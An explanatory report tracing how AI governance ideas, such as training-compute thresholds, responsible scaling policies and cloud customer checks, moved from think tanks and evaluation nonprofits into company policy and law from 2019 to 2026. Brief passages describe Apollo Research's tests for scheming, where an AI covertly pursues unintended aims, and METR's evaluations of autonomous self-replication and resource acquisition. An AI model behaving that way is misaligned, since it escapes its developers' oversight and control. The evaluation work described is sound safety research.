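# How AI governance ideas from think tanks and evaluation nonprofits reached company policy and law, 2019 to 2026

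## Who proposes AI rules, and how to tell whether a proposal mattered

AI governance is the set of company policies, agreements and laws meant to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Its newest part concerns a few leading AI companies, known in the field as labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between 2023 and 2026, these companies and several governments adopted rules for the most powerful AI systems. Labs promised to test for dangerous abilities and to hold back models whose dangers they could not yet contain. The European Union and three American states passed laws. Much of this had appeared earlier in papers, testimony and pilot projects by think tanks and by small nonprofits that test AI models.

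People disagree about what that overlap means. A think tank whose proposal turns up in a statute has a reason to tell its donors that it influenced the law. Critics who think a few like-minded groups have captured AI policy also claim that the influence was large, though they object to it. It may not have been large. Officials read widely and may have found the same idea elsewhere, and some proposals describe what companies were about to do anyway.

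### What the rules are about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts, while an older system might only sort photographs. A model that was among the most capable in 2023 is ordinary in 2026, so a law that listed the models it covered would soon be out of date. Regulators in the US and the EU instead used a measurable proxy, training compute.

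Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) and each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company can estimate this figure before training starts, and an outsider who knows the chips and the dates can roughly check it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, lists both as advantages of the measure, along with the tendency of models trained with more compute to be more capable. The paper also says that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter. A regulator can use the number to identify which models deserve a closer look, but not to decide which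 safeguards the developer should install.

The closer look is usually a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, and in particular whether it can do something dangerous. Some evaluations resemble exams. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, consists of 600 chemistry questions that either an honest chemist or a poisoner might ask. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models were generally right about half the time and the best reached about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill. The company also found that models mostly answered questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. This result concerns the models' safeguards, which a developer could improve without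 making the model any worse at chemistry.

Other evaluations give the model a computer and a task. ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, studied autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar obstacles on its own. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the fear of computer worms that trick people as well as exploit software, and that could grow to millions of copies. The proposed remedy was an if-then commitment, a promise to have stated safeguards in place or stop work if a model reaches a stated capability. If a model could replicate, for example, the developer might confine it to extremely secure settings or pause further development.

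All of this depends on the tests being good. ARC Evals admitted in the same post that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building measures that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

### The organisations

Think tanks produce research for people who make policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, began in 2018 at Oxford University under Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Its former staff work in government, at the leading labs and in other think tanks. RAND is an American nonprofit research organisation that studies subjects from health care to national security. It now does its AI work in its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, opened in January 2019 inside the university's school of foreign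 service. CSET says it provides data-driven analysis of the security implications of new technology. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, or CLTR, is based in Whitehall, the government quarter of London, and works on extreme risks such as engineered pandemics and major AI accidents. It offers officials what it calls "extra hands".

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is the legal specialist among these groups. It grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, whose founders met at Harvard Law School in 2019 and looked at pandemics and institutional design before deciding that AI was the most urgent legal problem. In *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI claims that its research on the EU's AI rules "has significantly shaped regulatory implementation in the European Union", which is the strongest claim any of these groups makes about its own influence.

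Evaluation nonprofits test AI models, and some also propose rules for what should follow from the tests. METR began as ARC Evals, part of a safety research group called the Alignment Research Center. METR says it took its new name and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models.

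Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, the organization presented at the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. It is no longer a nonprofit. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, saying that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand for its work. It raised money from investors and reserved board seats for "mission directors" independent of both the company and its funders.

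Labs write the policies that bind them and also propose rules for everyone else. Governments legislate and sign agreements, and some run testing institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate frontier models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US institute was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed an executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

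Ideas probably flow both ways between think tanks and governments. RAND says that it does not advocate for specific policies, and that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of topics. If so, a RAND report may resemble a later government rule only because the official who commissioned the report already had the rule in mind.

### Where a proposal can end up

A proposal can enter a company policy, a voluntary agreement or a binding law, and it matters a good deal which.

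A lab writes its own company policy and can rewrite it at any time. If the lab breaks it, the penalties are bad press and unhappy staff, unless a law adds heavier ones. The advantage of a company policy is that a lab can adopt one quickly. In a 2023 post, ARC Evals hoped that more than one lab would adopt a reasonably strong policy within months, that outsiders would then compare and criticise the results, and that regulators would eventually draw on the labs' experience and hire some of the people who had gained it. Some readers worried that company promises would replace law. ARC Evals revised the post in response a month after publication, and it now says of such policies that "we don't intend them as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future".

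A voluntary agreement has several signatories, usually including a government, which makes quiet withdrawal harder, but no court will enforce it. It can help bring about a law or take the place of one. On 29 September 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month.

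Binding law carries penalties and stays in force if a company changes its mind. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide for businesses, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois requires annual independent audits from 2028. Congress has passed nothing comparable. At the start of December 2026, one federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised, and its Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

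Some instruments fit more than one of these categories. An executive order, such as the one President Biden signed in 2023, binds federal agencies, but it can require companies to act only under powers Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives a company a way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act, which is mandatory. Safety frameworks began as labs' own promises, and California law now also requires large developers to publish them.

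### Four tests of influence

*Priority* means having published the idea first in a form that others could adopt, such as a paper that names a trigger and a duty. An interview remark that labs ought to be careful does not qualify.

A *match* is wording or numbers that appear in both the proposal and the rule. The more unusual the shared item, the stronger the evidence that the proposal influenced the rule. The phrase "appropriate safeguards" could come from anywhere, but an unusual figure is less likely to be a coincidence, and a shared mistake is even less likely to be one.

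*Access* means a role in the drafting, and its strength varies widely. METR responded to the US telecommunications agency's request for comment on AI accountability in June 2023, to two draft guidance documents from federal standards bodies in 2024, to a proposed reporting rule that October, and to the White House science office in March 2025. Anyone may answer a public consultation, so these responses are evidence of effort more than access. METR's paid contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risk is better evidence. So is having a former colleague who helps draft the text, and both GovAI and LawAI say they have alumni in government.

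The *counterfactual* test is whether the rule would have been adopted anyway, at about the same time and with about the same content. This can't be tested directly, but some evidence can suggest that it would have been, such as an official draft that predates the paper, rival groups independently proposing the same thing, or the same rule appearing in a country where the originator had no contacts. Influence is often a matter of degree. An originator may have brought a rule forward by a year or changed a number in it, even if the rule would have existed anyway.

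A proposal can pass the tests of priority and match without having influenced the rule. If a think tank publishes a paper in March proposing that labs keep their safety test records for seven years, and in September a ministry issues a rule with the same period and nearly the same sentence, readers will probably conclude that the ministry copied the paper, but the timing and wording don't prove it.

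Suppose the ministry had shown a rough draft to a few outside experts the previous winter, including the think tank staff who wrote the paper, and the draft already said seven years. Then the paper took the sentence from the ministry. The think tank may still have influenced the rule, perhaps by talking officials out of something worse over the winter, but the March date is no evidence of that. Or suppose there was no consultation, and the think tank and the ministry each took the figure from the existing requirement that American auditors keep their working papers for seven years. The ministry's rule would then have said seven years even if the think tank had never existed. Dated drafts would reveal the winter consultation, but only a search for older uses of the number would turn up the auditing requirement.

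The tests conflict in the case of responsible scaling policies, where access probably explains more than the order of publication. METR dates the ARC Evals post on these policies to 26 September 2023, and a footnote in the post cites discussions of the idea by a California state senator, the UK science secretary Michelle Donelan and Anthropic. The dates alone suggest that ARC Evals took up a phrase already in use. But ARC Evals writes at the start of the post that it had "been consulting with several parties", and the acknowledgements credit Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content and design. This is, however, ARC Evals' own account of who thought of what.

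### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- January 2019: Georgetown University establishes CSET.
- 2021: GovAI leaves Oxford University and becomes an independent nonprofit.
- June 2023: ARC Evals submits comments to the US government on AI accountability policy.
- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: ARC Evals publishes its post on responsible scaling policies.
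- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 2023: The UK hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- December 2023: ARC Evals becomes METR, a standalone nonprofit.
- May 2024: AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill.
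- February 2025: METR publishes a list of frontier safety policies from companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2025: Newsom signs California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- September 2026: President Trump and leading AI executives sign a voluntary accord at the White House.

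## Training-compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. American rules mostly use 10²⁶ operations, and the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. The idea grew out of measurements that had little to do with law, and about five years passed before it had a specific number.

### From a measurement to a number

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", estimated the compute, or amount of arithmetic, used to train well-known AI systems. It focused on compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", unlike algorithms and data, the other two drivers of progress. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012, compared with roughly every two years before that. It made modest policy recommendations, such as more public funding for academic AI research, and proposed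 no limits on compute.

The researchers estimated training compute in two ways. If a paper described the network in enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation (the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches), usually 33%. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, the chip method gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations and the direct count gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. Even so, OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three.

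Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, later took on much of this record-keeping. Its data, which *Training Compute Thresholds* relies on, show training compute growing about fourfold a year since 2010. That is slower than OpenAI's estimate, but at that rate frontier training runs still grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in under two years.

A few researchers wrote the papers that took the discussion from measuring compute to governing it. Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer who later worked at GovAI, argued in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) that compute is easier to govern than talent, ideas or data, because data centres take up space and use a lot of energy, and only a few companies make the chips. He wanted governments to keep large amounts of compute away from less cautious developers, but gave no threshold. In a footnote, he guessed that governments might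 one day classify AI hardware as weapons.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how a government could check that a lab was obeying rules on training. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model they were training, inspectors would compare a sample of the snapshots with the lab's training records, and governments would track the chips from the factory onwards. Shavit listed total training compute first among the properties an inspector could verify, and he suggested reporting requirements for large training runs. But his sample rule left the threshold unspecified, as "greater than X FLOPs". He wrote that the value should depend on what models of that size could do, and that nobody could yet predict this reliably.

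Four months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the X with a figure. Its appendix on legal definitions suggests that any general-purpose model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP", could count as potentially dangerous. Models below that threshold could have a blanket exemption, which would spare academics and small companies. According to a footnote, the compute alone for a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. The paper presents this approach as one of several options and makes no definite recommendation.

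This is the earliest number in the papers traced here, though testimony or drafts from the first half of 2023 may contain an earlier one. RAND also recommended 10²⁶ in work connected with the 2023 US executive order.

The appendix suggests two refinements that got much less attention than the threshold itself. The first is to lower the threshold automatically, using a formula tied to how well new models score on standard tests, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. Later laws left any adjustment to officials. The second is to set minimal rules for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, because someone could download an open model from just below it and train it further.

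### Arithmetic at the threshold

Suppose a lab has 25,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they average 40% of their top speed. The cluster then performs 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations a second. It reaches 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, and passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in less than 12 days.

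If an outsider knows the number of chips and the dates but assumes OpenAI's 33% utilisation instead of the true 40%, they would estimate about 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations and wrongly conclude that the lab stayed below the American threshold. Outside checks can therefore tell a 10²⁴ run from a 10²⁶ run but can't settle a close case. The lab's cloud provider has the usage records, so it could confirm the total without seeing the model or the data.

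In the same example, running 25,000 chips for 116 days takes about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $125 million at $1.80 an hour, the optimistic rental price that *Training Compute Thresholds* assumes. The paper estimates about $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, which implies chips that work closer to their top speed. At either price, a university laboratory would not cross the threshold by accident, and a company that can afford the run can probably afford the compliance paperwork. This advantage shrinks over time. The number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so the cost of reaching any fixed threshold keeps falling.

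Compute limits are also hard to game. To stay below one, a developer has to use less compute, which produces a weaker model if the algorithms and data stay the same. By contrast, a developer can stay below a limit on test scores by training the model to do slightly worse on that test.

### A chain of weak links

Regulators care about risk, and compute is three steps away from it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Leonie Koessler find a weakness at each step.

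The first link is between training compute and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data such as the next word in a text. Researchers have found that loss falls along fairly regular curves, called scaling laws, as training compute rises. This is the strongest of the three links, but it is only a pattern in past results and could weaken if developers moved away from deep learning or if the main training run came to matter less.

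For a compute threshold to work, lower loss also has to mean greater capability. Usually it does, but larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Part of that suddenness comes from the tests, since one that gives credit only for exactly right answers can show no progress for a long time and then a jump.

The last step, from capability to risk, depends on facts outside the model that can't be learned from information about its training. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and the people who patch the software. The resulting harm depends on which side benefits more, how many people want to do harm, and how well institutions cope with attacks.

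Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Nobody has measured the real correlations.

That is why Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be only a first filter. They compare it to the first step of the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. The assessment goes further only if it does. Their general rule is that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duties it triggers should be. A compute threshold is suitable for requiring developers to notify a regulator or run tests, but a ban on release would need better evidence, such as the results of those tests.

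### The American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was the first American measure to use a compute threshold for AI models. It covered any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". Companies had to tell the government about training such models, describe how they protected the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10²³, which the cluster in the example above would pass in under three hours.

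The biological threshold can't have come from *Frontier AI Regulation*. Anderljung and colleagues left specialised models, even dangerous ones, out of their definition of frontier AI because they thought narrower rules would suit such models better.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand certain information from industry. Both figures applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, and METR commented on it that October. The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

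The 10²⁶ threshold remained a reference point after the order was revoked. That same month, the outgoing administration had published the AI Diffusion Framework, export rules that used 10²⁶ to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The Trump administration dropped the framework too. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10²⁶ as a standard for additional scrutiny, although no federal rule in force used it.

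California then adopted a training-compute threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The vetoed SB 1047 had instead covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

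New York's RAISE Act began with the same two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can gain much of the larger model's ability with very little training compute of its own. In later negotiations with the legislature, Governor Hochul secured a $500 million revenue test like California's.

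### How the EU arrived at 10²⁵

The European Parliament's position of June 2023 placed duties on all foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. That autumn the Parliament, the member states and the European Commission negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, and they moved towards tiers, with the heaviest duties for a few of the strongest models. Think tanks were also pushing for tiers, and The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), published on 27 September, was a blueprint for such a regime. A deal on tiers seemed close after the meeting of 24 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. For a meeting on 9 November, the Parliament's two lead negotiators drafted four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs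 to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

Google lobbied against the tiers, arguing in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* that compute tracks ability only if the architecture, the training algorithm and the data stay the same, and that in practice all three keep changing. It pointed to LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well. It also argued that two models trained with the same compute could differ greatly in safety if only one was built on carefully checked data and tested throughout. Google wanted regulators to judge models by their performance, as cars are judged in crash tests, and to leave the details to voluntary codes.

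The point about small models is good and has become stronger. The two imagined models are less of a problem for the threshold than Google suggested, because if crossing it leads to testing, both models get tested and the tests show which is safer. Google's crash tests also needed a way to choose which models to test, and the company admitted that suitable benchmarks were not yet well established.

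In November 2023, *Byte by byte*, by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, concluded that big technology companies had enjoyed privileged access and had largely prevented rules on foundation models. That conclusion was premature, because the deal of 8 December included a tier of rules based on training compute.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a commentary from soon after the deal, reports that negotiators considered figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ before settling on 10²⁵. The example cluster would pass the lowest of these in 100 seconds. On 11 December, Commission officials told journalists that they had aimed to capture the current generation of frontier models, according to *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They also said that lawmakers had not discussed whether the figure would cover any particular model, such as GPT-4 or Google's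 Gemini. Aiming at the current generation would seem to require a rough idea of how much compute GPT-4 had used.

In a 9 December statement on the deal, Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and one or two other models exceeded it.

The final Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it may try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can designate models below the threshold using other evidence, including benchmarks and the number of users, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation. California's definition gives developers no way to rebut the classification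 and regulators no power to designate other models.

The Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release. One of its recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at its start, says this includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total and that measuring it again for every new version would be a burden. Labs have since used much more compute after the main run for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so the Act's wider count looks like the better choice.

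In July 2025 the Commission added a second, lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its consultation paper had suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines use 10²³ and, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, also require that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather-forecasting model therefore does not qualify, however much compute it used. The American biological threshold is also 10²³, but its purpose is unrelated.

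### Objections to compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the language-model company Cohere, published the best-known critique of training-compute thresholds in 2024, arguing that compute is a poor measure of risk and that fixed thresholds soon go out of date. She had been a listed contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which noted that contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers based on her essay, recommends thresholds that move over time, additional measures of risk and clearer rules for counting operations. It also warns that attention to large models could draw safety staff away from present-day harms.

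Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed the existing rules, most of which already use compute only as a filter. But they accept much of her argument that fixed thresholds become outdated. There are reasons to update a threshold in either direction. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models. Reasons to raise it are that cheaper chips let smaller companies train models above the threshold, and that experience may show models of that size are harmless.

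Calling the threshold a first filter is a good answer to complaints that it catches harmless models, because a company whose model turns out to be safe loses only some time on notices and tests. It is a much weaker answer when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to look at that model more closely. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw in 2023 that this would become more likely as algorithms improved. The EU can use its designation power in such cases, but officials have to notice the model first.

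Improvements after training widen the gap. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that fine-tuning and similar methods can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by five to twenty. By those estimates, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

Inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, causes a similar problem because it does not count toward the training total. Since late 2024, labs have sold "reasoning" models that work through many intermediate steps before replying and often do better when allowed more steps. The same model can therefore be more capable for a user who spends more. A training-compute threshold can still show which models deserve testing, but a tester who gives a model a small budget may underestimate what a wealthy user could get out of it.

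In 2023 Hacker thought the EU's threshold covered too few models, but as large models have multiplied, the complaint has become that it covers too many. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

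*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements between August and October 2024. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about how much weight to give training compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts compute as an initial metric, much as Heim and Koessler do.

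Recent rules combine compute with other criteria. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a review by the law firm Cravath, lists benchmark scores, revenue, number of users, types of use and number of model parameters as candidates. California and New York chose revenue, which mainly shows who can afford to comply. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a very powerful model in California and owe only the lighter duties. The EU's benchmarks and user counts come closer to measuring danger or reach, but they are harder to apply before a model is in use.

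### Where the two numbers came from

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July 2023, more than three months before the executive order that set the American threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The matching figure is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because a drafter in 2023 who wanted to exempt existing models and cover the next generation would have looked for a round number just above GPT-4's training compute, and 10²⁶ was the obvious one. The paper also counts only floating-point operations, while the order counts "integer or floating-point operations". RAND recommended 10²⁶ too, so the order's figure could also have come from there, and a threshold at or near it might well have appeared without the July paper. The paper by itself is no evidence that any of its contributors helped draft the order.

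The order's influence on California is much clearer. SB 53 repeats the order's phrase about integer and floating-point operations almost word for word, and two drafters would be unlikely to write that phrase independently. The $100 million figure in SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE also appears in the 2023 footnote, but drafters could have reached roughly the same figure on their own by estimating the cost of 10²⁶ operations at the chip prices of the time.

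The EU's threshold does not match the number think tanks proposed. Negotiators considered 10²⁶ but chose 10²⁵, apparently to cover models that already existed. They may still have taken the idea of using training compute as the measure from the think tanks. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* links the EU approach to the July 2023 paper and credits GovAI with suggesting compute as a measure, but its reference for that credit is a paper on trends in training compute, which is weak evidence.

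The EU could also have set its threshold by number of users, as its Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Google's paper shows that user numbers were under discussion for AI as well. Without the work on compute, the negotiators would probably still have created a top tier, but they might have defined it by users, which would have covered models only after they became popular.

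The strongest evidence that outside researchers had access to EU policymakers dates from after the EU chose its threshold. In 2025 the Commission's research centre published an outside study of the AI Act's threshold. The study was also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, and its four authors included Heim and Jaime Sevilla, a founder of Epoch AI.

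## Customer checks by cloud providers

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, whose usage records can show whether a training run has crossed a compute threshold. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty for cloud computing would require these providers to check who their largest customers are and report some of them to the government. The idea comes from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious transactions.

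An executive order in October 2023 included a version of the duty for foreign customers, and a proposed rule followed three months later, but the duty seems never to have taken effect. As of late 2026, the US has a different rule, aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad.

### How the check would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gave the most detailed early design for customer checks. Janet Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School.

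Egan and Heim suggested that the duty begin at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. A provider can estimate how close a customer is to this threshold by multiplying the chip-hours on the bill by the chip's top speed. This overstates the total, because chips rarely run at top speed. The 25,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would appear to perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations instead of its true 10²⁶. The bill also includes experiments and abandoned attempts, which Egan and Heim think could bring a developer's total to two to four times the compute of the training run itself. Both errors lead the provider to check too many customers, which is better than checking too few in a first filter.

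The provider would know about most customers this large in advance, since anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. For the rest, it would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

The checks resemble those for opening a company bank account. The customer would provide proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the names of its beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would check these against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

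Providers would then report to the government only those customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, which the government would define. Egan and Heim wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department to handle the reports. Possible signs of high risk include a name on a US sanctions list, funding from an unclear source, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day had needed. The government could order the provider to pause or end the customer's service.

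In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined what a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data. A provider can see how much compute a customer uses, and they think that with some further development it could probably also tell whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one. It can't find out what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, so it learns little about whether a training run was safe. They hope that "confidential computing" services will one day let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

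### From hackers to AI developers

The American requirement for customer checks began as a computer security measure. In January 2021, in his last days in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. In the SolarWinds breach, discovered the previous year, hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks partly by hijacking Microsoft's cloud services. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, report that the rules stalled early in the Biden administration after industry objected. The administration committed to carrying out the order in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy.

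Microsoft proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (May 2023), but left open who should collect and keep the customer data. OpenAI and RAND argued for similar checks over the following months, and RAND took its recommendation to the Senate. Microsoft would have had to carry out the checks itself, so its support is some evidence that it thought them workable, though a large provider can also bear the cost more easily than a small one.

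On 22 September 2023 Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House was considering such a requirement for its forthcoming executive order on AI. The Commerce Department would write rules requiring cloud companies to disclose when a customer bought more than a certain amount of compute. Egan and Heim published their paper four weeks later, on 20 October.

The order, which President Biden signed on 30 October, required cloud providers to run an identification programme for foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. For American developers, it relied on the companies' own reports. Heim and colleagues thought this left a gap, since developers have growing reasons to hide what they are doing. They wanted providers to keep records on domestic customers too, so that officials could compare a developer's reports with the provider's records.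 They also wanted to cover companies that train models in their own data centres, so that a lab could not avoid the duty by not counting itself as a customer.

### The proposed rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined Trump's identity checks with Biden's reports on AI training. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and identify the beneficial owners of each foreign account. The rule would also have covered resellers, which buy cloud capacity and sell it on.

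A provider that learned a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model would have had to tell the department how much compute the run would use and when it would start and finish. It would also have had to describe the model and the customer's security practices, including any past breaches. The department could then have used "special measures" to make the provider close an account or refuse to open one. Allison and Triolo point out that providers don't normally hold much of this information and would have had to get it from customers. A provider could have checked the size of the run against its own bills, but it had no similar way to check what a customer said about its security.

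The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and planned to issue a final rule by the end of the year. The Biden administration left office without issuing one, and no final version appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the instruction to collect reports on AI training. His own 2021 order, with its instruction to verify foreign customers, stayed in force.

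### Renting chips abroad

American policy has since turned to a narrower problem, Chinese companies renting advanced chips in other countries. Export rules of October 2023 barred shipping such chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules did not specify whether this included a Chinese company that only rented time on the chips. Data centres multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbours, partly to serve Chinese customers.

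On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, put an interim final rule into force, which applies at once while the agency collects comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

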